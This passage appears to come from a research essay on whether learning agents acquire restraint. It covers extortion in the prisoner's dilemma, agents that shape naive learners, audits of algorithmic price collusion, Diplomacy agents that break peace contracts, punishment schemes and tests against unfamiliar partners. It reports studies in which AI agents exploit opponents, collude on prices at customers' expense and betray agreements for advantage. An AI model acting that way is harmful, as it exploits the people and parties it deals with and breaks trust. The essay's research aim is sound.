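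The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The victim averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1. The victim would still do worse by always defecting, which would earn it only 1. A naive learner that faces this strategy therefore learns to cooperate fully and stays exploited, although its behavior viewed alone would look like perfect restraint.

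Extortioners do badly against each other. If each player's surplus has to be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so each player gets 1. To study how this affects whole populations, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated extortioners alongside permanent defectors, unconditional cooperators, tit for tat and Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift).

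Extortioners were never the most common strategy, but they helped cooperation get started. In a population of permanent defectors, an extortioner earns the same as the defectors, so extortioners can multiply by chance. Once defectors are rare, Pavlov players can spread, because they cooperate with each other while extortioners keep each other's payoffs low. A population with only defectors and Pavlov players could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe extortion as a catalyst for cooperation rather than a stable outcome.

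Extortion can still persist in two cases. The first is in very small populations (up to about ten players in the simulations), where doing better than a particular rival matters more than earning a lot. The second is when the two players come from separate populations that evolve at different speeds. Extortioners then never play each other, and the slower-evolving population gains the advantage. In one simulation of hosts and the microbes that live in them, the slower-evolving hosts took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

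By analogy, a company that seldom updated its negotiating agent might get better terms from a rival that retrained its own agent every day. But changing slowly helps only if the agent has the right strategy. In the experiment by Piche and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B never changed, and its opponent learned to exploit it.

A player that keeps changing its policy can exploit an opponent more than a fixed extortioner can. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to discover a learning rule for the prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. By the end of 50 matches between an agent using this rule and a naive learner, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. These rates imply that the naive learner got about 0.6 a round, less than the 1 it could have got by always defecting. A fixed extortioner cannot push a victim below 1. When the researchers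 had the agent use its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how the agent's policy kept changing.

Extortion works on an opponent that cares only about its own reward, but people often care about other things too. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer program. In every case, people would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. Against a generous program, their cooperation rose from about 31% in the first three rounds to 85% in the last three. Against a strongly extortionate program, it was still only about 33% at the end. The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that their opponent was a computer, which suggests that the players who didn't know had been refusing an unfair deal from what they took to be another person.

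### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents that anticipated each other's learning became cooperative with each other when their training group also contained naive learners, which did not anticipate learning, but not when the group contained only agents like themselves. Training against naive learners moved the agents from mutual defection towards extortion. Two agents that are good at extortion put pressure on each other to cooperate, so training against each other then moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

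Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained the same effect in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* without building any model of the opponent's learning into the agents. They used small neural networks that could remember every earlier round of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator.

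Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five randomly set probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the other player's moves. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm or one that predicts how the game will continue and favours the more promising moves.

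Weis and colleagues then trained agents in separate stages to find out why:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise how an opponent behaved and to switch to the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent still adapted during each game, the new one could lead it into cooperating on unfair terms. With the standard algorithm, the new agent earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation.
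3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during a game, and further training strengthened the change. Agents that used the standard algorithm sometimes fell back into defection later, depending on the run.

In the mixed training, an agent has to adapt quickly because it meets many different unfamiliar agents, and adapting quickly lets other learners shape it. Shaping usually requires one agent that learns fast and another that learns slowly. Here each agent does both, since it adapts quickly within a game and its weights change slowly between games.

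The strangers gave an agent little reason to cooperate. Under these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the other player's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 0.5. Suppose for simplicity that a stranger responds only to its opponent's last move, cooperating with one random probability after cooperation and another after defection. The first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.5 in only one case in eight, and in the rest the best reply is to defect. Practice against such a pool rewards an agent for testing how its opponent responds, and much less often for cooperating.

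Two further experiments by Weis and colleagues ended in mutual defection. In the first, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents met only each other. In the second, they kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. They revealed a fixed strategy's full set of probabilities, but identified another learner only as a learner. The opponents in this second experiment were as varied as before, so variety alone cannot be enough to produce cooperation. Cooperation also required that the agents couldn't play well without finding out what their opponent was like.

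### Past selves and strangers

These results seem to conflict with the language model experiments. In their ablation without the added term, Piche and colleagues drew half of an agent's opponents from saved earlier versions of itself, and the agents still became greedy. Weis and colleagues drew half from random strategies, and the agents became cooperative. The share of varied opponents was the same in both experiments, so something else must explain the different outcomes.

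One plausible explanation is that past selves are too similar. A naive learner that drifts towards defection fills the store with versions of itself from different stages of that drift. If none of them retaliates, defecting is the best reply to all of them, and the agent gains nothing by finding out which one it has met. Among random strangers, by contrast, a few reward cooperation and most don't. On this view, the result depends on whether opponents respond differently to the same treatment and whether the agent has to discover how.

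This is an inference, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. Piche and colleagues trained language models on ten-round games, and Weis and colleagues trained small networks on 100-round games. Neither team trained its agents against the other team's mix of opponents. A direct test would train the same language model once against earlier versions of itself and once against random strangers, with everything else unchanged.

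Training against past selves still helped when the agents had another reason to retaliate. With the added term, removing past selves from training lowered the score in Split No-Comm from 111.4 to 82.7, close to the score for greedy play. So past selves may help preserve reciprocity without being able to create it.

Training only against naive learners can teach an agent aggression. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament that included chicken, where each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Two shaping methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners. They learned to go straight, because a naive learner does better by swerving when its opponent always goes straight. When they met the agent with the discovered rule, which didn't give way to them, most games ended in crashes. Their scores against copies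 of themselves were the lowest in the tournament. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two methods had mainly learned to exploit because they had never trained against any other kind of opponent.

This is closer to escalation than anything in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, where the worst a player can do is refuse to cooperate. An agent trained only against opponents who back down has had no chance to learn what happens when one stands firm.

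The discovered rule had trained against a mixture of copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies and opponents trained to exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperated with copies in 93.4% of rounds but exploited naive learners. However, when it trained against copies, Lee and colleagues gave each player the average of their two payoffs. This works like a shared reward, so the cooperation between copies is not good evidence that self-interested training produces restraint.

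### How naive self-play can reach Pavlov

Naive self-play can also escape defection without varied opponents. In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, two Q-learners that share a table of estimates move in stages from always defecting to Pavlov. First, each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting again. The estimate for cooperating starts out higher than the value of mutual defection, so the estimate for defecting eventually falls below it and both players try cooperating.

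The agents still defect after a round of mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting. This lowers the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation until continuing to cooperate looks better, and from then on both play Pavlov.

The starting estimates have to lie within certain limits. Suppose mutual cooperation has a payoff of 4 instead of the usual 3, the other payoffs are 5, 1 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.6. Permanent defection is then worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 and permanent cooperation 10. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth (1 + 0.6 × 4)/(1 − 0.36), or about 5.3. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 2.5 and 5.3, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 5.3 and 10. If the second estimate starts too low, the players never stop alternating.

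The learning steps must also be small, and random exploration must be rare. With exploration, the proof guarantees only that the players will very probably reach either Pavlov or the alternating policy. In simulations where the agents picked the less promising move 20% of the time, no cooperation survived.

A developer can't set such estimates directly in a neural network, so Bertrand and colleagues first trained the agent against an opponent that moved at random. Because this opponent cooperated half the time, the agent learned to defect, but its estimates were higher than mutual defection could justify. When it later played against itself, it switched to Pavlov. Here too, the result depended on an early opponent that was unlike the agent.

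The proof relies on the shared table, and nobody has yet extended it to separate learners. But Bertrand and colleagues point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time, although they kept switching strategies.

### Which learning rules survive selection

Developers also choose between learning rules, and may drop those that perform badly. McAvoy and colleagues had selfish learning compete with a rule called fairness-mediated team learning. This rule accepts changes that raise the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and mostly accepts changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart.

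If such a learner and a selfish one start out defecting against each other, the first begins to cooperate occasionally. It can then make its cooperation depend on what the selfish player does, until cooperating becomes the selfish player's best reply. The effect is similar to LOLA's, but the learner needs to know only both players' payoffs and does not have to predict how the other will learn.

In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies before selection acted on the learning rules. With more than about 60 chances, the fairer rule could take over even if only one in a thousand players used it at the start. Between those numbers, the winner depended on how common each rule already was.

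Both parts of the rule were necessary. Players that cared only about the total came to cooperate unconditionally, and selfish opponents exploited them, while players that cared only about fairness got equal but low payoffs. Selfish learning could still do about as well as the rule in some games, including certain versions of the snowdrift game, whose payoffs have the same order as those of hawk-dove. In these versions, selfish learners already reach the highest possible total, even if they share it unequally, so the rule cannot raise it further.

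The results show that one particular rule can displace selfish learning, but they don't rule out a third rule that could displace both. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma. In its model, all players learn from their own payoffs but differ in how sensitive they are to them. A very sensitive player almost always switches to a move with a higher payoff, while an insensitive one switches more or less at random. In single-round prisoner's dilemmas, the more sensitive player defected more and got higher payoffs, so selection kept increasing both sensitivity and defection. The fairer rule escapes mutual defection by making cooperation depend on what the other player did before, which players in this model can't do.

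Being less sensitive could be an advantage in the snowdrift game. In an example from Couto and colleagues, a player that gives way while the other doesn't gets 0.1, and would get 0 if it stopped giving way. An insensitive player stops anyway 45% of the time, because it has so little to lose. Its more sensitive opponent then tends to give way, and the insensitive player gets 1.5. It goes back to giving way only 27% of the time, since doing so would lower its payoff to 1. The insensitive player therefore spends more of its time in the better position, because its opponent is quicker to give way in a standoff.

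## Whether learned restraint rests on a real threat

Agents that learn to cooperate often retaliate when a partner defects. This deters defection only if the defector loses more from the retaliation than it gained by defecting. Experimenters can check this directly in trained agents, unlike in animals or governments.

### The deviation test

The experimenter first switches off learning, so both agents keep their current policies, and lets them settle into their usual pattern. Next, the experimenter forces one agent to defect for a round, hands control back to its policy and records how both agents respond. Finally, the experimenter holds the other agent's policy fixed and calculates the most that any plan could earn against it. If no plan earns more than the usual pattern, the threat is real.

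The last step is still needed after comparing what the forced agent gained in one round with what it lost afterwards. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) sets out the one-shot deviation principle, which seems to justify stopping at that comparison. Under this principle, a set of strategies is in equilibrium after every possible history if no player can gain by deviating for a single round and then returning to its strategy. But the principle requires checking every situation, including those that arise only after somebody has deviated. A check that starts only from the usual pattern can miss a plan that would leave the agent better off.

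Suppose an agent always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.95. Its partner also cooperates, except that it defects for one round after any round in which it cooperated and the agent defected. If an experimenter forces the agent to defect once, the agent gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, 0 instead of 3 in the next while its partner retaliates, and 3 in every round after that. The agent gains 2 and loses 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so defecting leaves it 0.85 worse off.

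An agent that defected in every round, however, would alternate between payoffs of 5 and 1. Two such rounds are worth 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95, while two rounds of cooperation are worth 3 + 0.95 × 3 = 5.85, so defecting scores higher even though the partner retaliates every time. The forced agent did badly because it went back to cooperating just as its partner retaliated. An agent that planned ahead would defect in that round too and get 1 instead of 0.

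### Pricing agents that punish and forgive

Economists have used this kind of test on agents that set prices, where restraint means not undercutting a rival. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) claims that Q-learning agents learn to punish and then forgive.

In their main experiment, two agents sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, each agent chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the round before, so there were 225 possible situations. Sellers that cared only about the current round would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. The agents chose prices at random at first and explored less over time. After training, they earned on average 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

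Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to undercut the other for one round. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then rose back to their old level, in most cases within five to seven rounds. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3–4% on average.

The agents never learned to retaliate permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that an exploring agent eventually undercuts by accident, and permanent retaliation would then trap both agents at low prices. They also compared each agent's policy with the best reply to its rival's. In about half of the runs, both agents played a best reply at their usual prices, and on average an agent fell short of the best reply by 0.2%. They concluded that even a smart opponent would find "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms" after training.

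### An audit finds deviations that pay

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market and trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million rounds each. They measured prices with a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775.

The forced undercut produced the same pattern as before. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs prices later returned to their old level or cycle. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%). On average, the cheater gained 0.035 in the round of the undercut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

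Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best plan against each frozen partner, taking the partner's reactions into account. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have profited by deviating. The best plan would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents could not have gained.

Both results can be true for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma example. The forced agent undercuts once, then returns to a policy that handles the resulting price war badly. The best plan prepares for the rival's reaction. Retaliation therefore deters a single undercut but not a well-planned series of moves.

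The agents have little chance to discover such a series during training. As exploration fades, they rarely leave their usual prices, so for most of the 225 situations their estimates are based on a few tries or on the values they started with. An exploring agent also tends to cut its price for one round and then return to its policy, much like the forced agent in the test. It can learn from this that isolated undercuts are unprofitable, but it learns little about longer plans. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the deviations that would be profitable.

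In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that both agents were playing a best reply in about half of their runs, but in the audit this was true of only one pair out of 1,024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one-step improvements. That may not explain the gap, because the 2020 paper describes a comparison with the best reply to the rival's final strategy, which sounds like the full calculation.

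Differences in training explain at most part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs is a small sample, but that average is far above 0.2%.

An earlier experiment in a similar market supports the audit. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) froze one agent of a trained pair and trained the other one further. The retrained agent learned to exploit its partner if the pair had been charging high prices, using a more complicated strategy than a one-round undercut, but found no better strategy if the pair had been pricing competitively. An ordinary learner can therefore find the profitable deviation once its partner stops adapting.

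### What the audit's other tests add

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced agents to raise their prices. A price rise helps the rival, which can then sell more, yet the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit Epivent and Lambin with finding this first. The result suggests that the agents were reacting to an unfamiliar situation and not to being cheated. It doesn't rule out a threat, because a seller that punished every departure from an agreed price would also cut its price.

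The return to high prices is weak evidence of forgiveness. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Pairs with random policies also returned to their old prices 70% of the time, although they took about 14 rounds instead of 5.

The return to mutual cooperation doesn't show that the threat was empty. Two Pavlov players also return to it from every possible situation, even when the payoffs make their retaliation a real deterrent. The calculation of the best deviation is much stronger evidence against deterrence than the recovery is.

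In another test, each agent faced a scripted opponent that started at a high price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if undercut. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents had undercut it, and they never returned to high prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The agents had evidently not learned a general rule about opponents that retaliate. But neither test shows whether an agent's original partner deterred it, since both replaced that partner with an unfamiliar one.

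The agents' simple design did not rule out punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, and both fit into the table of 225 situations that the agents used.

### The case for calling it collusion

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) offers the best reply, though it predates the audit. It distinguishes genuine collusion, in which punishment holds prices up, from spurious collusion, in which agents have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. If the agents just hadn't learned this, they should also fail to undercut when punishment is impossible.

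One experiment tested whether restraint depends on a real threat by training agents to set prices in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who would pay up to 2. Agents without memory, which cannot respond to an undercut, almost always ended up charging the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. Agents with memory also priced competitively when their discount factor was low, meaning they gave little weight to future profits. As the discount factor rose, so did prices, until the agents earned more than 80% of monopoly profits.

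This is what deterrence predicts, but the result depended on random exploration. Agents that explored only because they started with very optimistic estimates reached high prices even without memory, a case Calvano and colleagues call spurious.

They also reply that textbook permanent retaliation punishes a departure from the collusive price in either direction, so agents that punish price rises may still be colluding. But they admit it is puzzling that agents should learn this by trial and error.

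In the 2020 experiment, both agents responded to a small forced undercut by cutting their prices further in the next round, then returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues argue that the further cuts make sense as punishment but not as a mechanical return to a resting point. This argument is weaker for agents that follow a table, because the table can set any price on the way back.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Memory and patience clearly matter, so retaliation probably steers agents away from undercutting while they are still exploring. It can do this even if it is too mild to stop an opponent that plans ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso themselves accept that retaliation may help prevent simple undercuts, and call the deterrence incomplete.

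In theory, learned restraint can rest on either an empty threat or a real one. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) studies firms that set prices by Q-learning, with all their estimates starting at zero. If the firms happen to charge a high price throughout the exploration phase, their estimate for that price rises above zero while the estimates for all other prices stay at zero. Once exploration ends, they charge the high price forever because they have never learned that undercutting pays. A run of competitive prices can lock in the competitive price in the same way. But the paper also gives conditions under which the learned estimates produce permanent retaliation, which deters patient firms from undercutting.

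In a smaller market, a trained agent did learn a threat that passes the full test. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, used a Q-learner trained in simulated markets against other algorithms. The seller with the lower price got all 60 customers, each willing to pay up to 4. The agent had learned Pavlov, the strategy that two Q-learners with a shared table can provably reach. It charged 4, dropped to 1 after an undercut, and returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1.

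Two sellers that both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. A seller that undercuts at 3 earns 180 in that round and 30 in the next, when it is punished. Even if it keeps repeating this, each pair of rounds is worth 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5, compared with 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234 for staying at 4. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay, however carefully the seller plans.

People undercut the pricing agent anyway. Normann and colleagues recruited 300 participants, and two-thirds of them could either hand their pricing to the agent or take its advice. They had seen figures on its past performance and had practised against it. By the last of five games, prices were lower in markets where participants had access to the agent than in markets without it. A threat that makes an attack unprofitable can still fail to prevent it if the other side doesn't work out the consequences.

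### Restraint that harms customers

Customers pay the higher prices whether or not a threat sustains them. In the audit, the average price was about 20% above the competitive level, and the agents' restraint benefited only the two sellers.

Sivachandran and Paleja also cite real-world evidence from Germany, where profit margins rose at petrol stations in two-station markets where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Such market data show the harm but not the mechanism, because researchers cannot force a petrol station to undercut its rival and then work out its best plan.

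The right remedy depends on what keeps prices high. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that punishment does, so they penalise agents during training for responding differently after a rival has departed from the usual price. The method greatly reduced collusion in two kinds of simulated market. That fits the idea that retaliation had kept prices up, but the method also steers agents towards the competitive price, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of retaliation. If the audit is right, pairing the agents with new rivals would also lower prices, at least until they learned to coordinate.

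### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested threats in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players fight for territory on a map of Europe. Players can negotiate before each turn but don't have to keep their promises. The researchers took agents that had learned to play without negotiation and added procedures for making agreements. One was a peace contract, in which two players promise not to attack each other's units or territory on the next turn.

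Agents that made peace contracts and always kept them won up to 56% more often than agents that could not negotiate. But Deviators, which signed contracts and broke them whenever that looked advantageous, exploited these agents and won two to three times as often as they did.

Kramár and colleagues then built agents that punish, called sanctioning agents. A sanctioning agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning until another player breaks a contract with it. For the rest of the game, it maximises its own chance minus the deviator's. It would, for example, choose a move that lowered the deviator's chance by 5 percentage points over one that raised its own by 2. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents.

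These deviators broke contracts for even a slight advantage, so they were an easy test of the threat. Kramár and colleagues tuned a more careful deviator against six sanctioning agents. It broke a contract only when the immediate gain was large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. The researchers tried many combinations of these two thresholds and ran more than 40,000 games for each.

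The most successful version kept 99.8% of its contracts. When it broke one, it did so on turn 82 on average, late in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53% of those games. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. The threat of sanctions removed nearly all of the gain from cheating, although a search over two thresholds could have missed a better strategy.

The late betrayals also fit deterrence, since the deviator did best by waiting until the others could no longer punish it effectively. But Kramár and colleagues wrote the sanctioning into the agents instead of having them learn it from experience, so this is evidence about what a threat can do and doesn't show whether training produces one.

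The researchers doubt that sanctioning would survive further learning. Punishing an agent that breaks a contract lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, so a sanctioning agent that could learn might stop punishing or start breaking contracts itself. They describe a population of sanctioning agents as only near an equilibrium.

### Agents that learn to punish, and who pays

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) let agents learn whether to punish. Groups of five deep Q-learning agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, depending on the version of the experiment, an agent could punish its partner, an agent in another pair, or both. The punisher lost 10 points and its target lost 3. If the target had just defected, the punisher also received a reward.

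The outcome depended on the size of that reward. When it was 7, punishing a defector left the punisher 3 points worse off. No group learned to punish, and none settled on cooperation. When it was 12, the punisher came out 2 points ahead, and every version of the experiment led to cooperation.

When the reward was 7, a punisher was in the same position as a retaliator among doves, because everyone benefits if defectors face punishment but only the punisher bears the loss. Punishing defectors also improved an agent's reputation, and in some versions agents could choose partners by reputation, but this did not make up for losing 3 points.

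With the larger reward, the punisher received 12 points while the defector lost only 3, so most of the reward came from the designers, not from within the group. The designers also decided which punishments deserved a reward. The agents learned to punish in order to earn the reward, and deterrence was a by-product.

Even with the bounty, agents that could punish only their own partners at first punished cooperators as well as defectors, which discouraged cooperation. They started to target defectors after about 140 of the 2,000 training episodes, and cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350. As defectors became rare, the agents had fewer chances to earn the bounty and punished less. Cooperation then levelled off lower than in groups where outsiders did the punishing. In groups without a choice of partner, it also fluctuated slightly as defection and punishment rose and fell in turn.

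Players don't always need an extra reward to retaliate, because in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliating protects the player who does it. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, both sellers lose their high profits for a few rounds during a price war, and customers benefit.

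## Whether restraint lasts among strangers, after mistakes and near the end

Most of the agents described so far met the same partners they had trained with, and few could permanently disable an opponent. Outside training, an agent may make a mistake, meet a stranger, know when a game will end or get a chance to disarm a rival. Restraint that looked stable in training can break down in any of these situations.

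### Mistakes

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. If one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round while the first goes back to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. A second accident is as likely to cause mutual defection as to restore cooperation. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

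Making mistakes rarer only postpones the damage. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and at 0.1% after about 500, but the long-run average is 2.25 a round either way. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat does drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare. Permanent retaliation is even more fragile, because a single mistake leaves both players with about 1 a round from then on.

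One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after it defects. If g is too high, opponents can exploit the strategy. An opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 in the first round. In the next round it gets 3 if the generous player forgives it and 0 if not, so it loses 3(1 − g) on average. Defecting brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so the generous player can forgive up to one defection in three. If later rounds count for less, the player has to forgive less often. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 26%.

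When both players forgive a third of defections, a mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before one of them lets it pass. With errors in 1% of moves, the players average 2.97 points a round. Molander also concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without exposing a player to exploitation. In a computer tournament with noise, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) found that tit for tat did rather poorly and that strategies did well if they cooperated more than their partners.

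It helps if opponents can't predict which defections a player will forgive. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, also breaks the cycle of retaliation. But an opponent can defect every other round without retaliation and average 4 points a round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) attributes this weakness to the strategy's predictability.

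Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, recovers from mistakes differently. After an accidental defection, the players' moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperating. With errors in 1% of moves, two Pavlov players average 2.95.

Pavlov also avoids the drift that weakens tit for tat, in which unconditional cooperators gradually replace retaliators. If a Pavlov player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting until another accident stops it. The cooperator averages only about 1.5 points a round against Pavlov, while two Pavlov players average almost 3. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A Strategy of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift That Outperforms Tit-for-Tat*, reported that Pavlov did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

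However, Pavlov's single round of retaliation is too mild to deter defection under the usual payoffs. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, Pavlov is evolutionarily stable only if errors are rare enough and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to the sacrifice it requires. If players take turns, as they would in a negotiation by message, stable cooperation requires them to randomise after mutual defection, and none of the strategies that achieve it is evolutionarily stable.

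Agents are more likely to learn forgiveness if mistakes happen during training, because without mistakes they are never rewarded for forgiving. Calvano and colleagues say their pricing agents never learned to retaliate permanently because random exploration produced such mistakes.

### Different ideas of fairness

An agent that retaliates must decide what counts as an attack. Agents can learn the same definition by training together, but they may not if they train separately.

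Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied how agents interact after two developers train them separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can easily recognise mutual cooperation as the goal. A bargaining problem has several good outcomes, and the players prefer different ones.

In one of their examples, two players choose between options B and S and get nothing unless they choose the same one. B gives the first player 4 and the second 1, while S gives each of them 2. Players who want the highest total should choose B, and players who want the best result for the worse-off player should choose S. Players who want to maximise the product of their average payoffs should toss a coin between B and S, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. All three rules are impartial, because they would give the same answer if the players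 swapped places. But if one player follows the first rule and the other follows the second, they choose different options and both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA and with a form of tit for tat adapted to more complex games. The tit-for-tat agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises some measure of the players' joint welfare, and switches to punishment when it detects a departure from that policy. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they used the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they used different measures.

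LOLA agents, which have no explicit measure of welfare, also failed with strangers in the repeated B-or-S game. Different training runs had settled on different options, so agents can disagree even when their developers didn't choose different principles.

The other bargaining game was a version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players could collect one kind only by moving onto it together, and one player gained more from it than the other. Always taking these shared coins gave the highest combined reward, but the outcome was more equal if the disadvantaged player sometimes took a coin of its own. The tit-for-tat agents classified some of these moves as defection and punished them, even though the other agent was following an impartial rule. Retaliation protects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game it turned a disagreement about fairness into a conflict.

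Stastny and colleagues then let agents accept more than one measure of welfare. Such an agent punishes its opponent only if the opponent isn't following any rule the agent accepts. Coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common.

The drawback is that a flexible agent, which accepts several rules, ends up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. The table shows the effect in the B-or-S game, assuming two flexible agents settle on each option half the time.

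| | Second player insists on S | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **First player insists on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First player accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each player does better by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists, so choosing how stubborn to make an agent is itself a game of chicken. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, which companies with competing agents might have reasons to conceal.

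### Recent tests between separately trained agents

Cross-play is a test between separately trained agents. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which researchers train a set of agents independently and then evaluate every pair without further learning.

Separate training does not always cause problems. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared driving agents from five independent training runs. The agents drove about as successfully and realistically with agents from other runs as with those from their own.

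The training partners can matter more than the separation. In a shared control task, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that agents trained with partners from population-based training depended on the procedure that produced those partners. Agents trained with slow and inconsistent partners depended on it less, and did no worse with competent partners. This suggests that practice with error-prone partners may also prepare an agent for strangers. But both experiments tested coordination, where agents have no reason to attack, so neither can show whether restraint survives.

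### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, also covers conflict. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained a group of agents together in a game, then replaced some of them with bots the others had never encountered. The remaining agents could not learn during the test.

In these versions of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, eight players moved around a map and collected tokens that committed them to one move or the other. A player could then fire a beam at another to play a round. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, once on each agent's own reward and once on the group's average reward. The table gives the range of average scores across the three algorithms, excluding the bots' scores.

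| | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|
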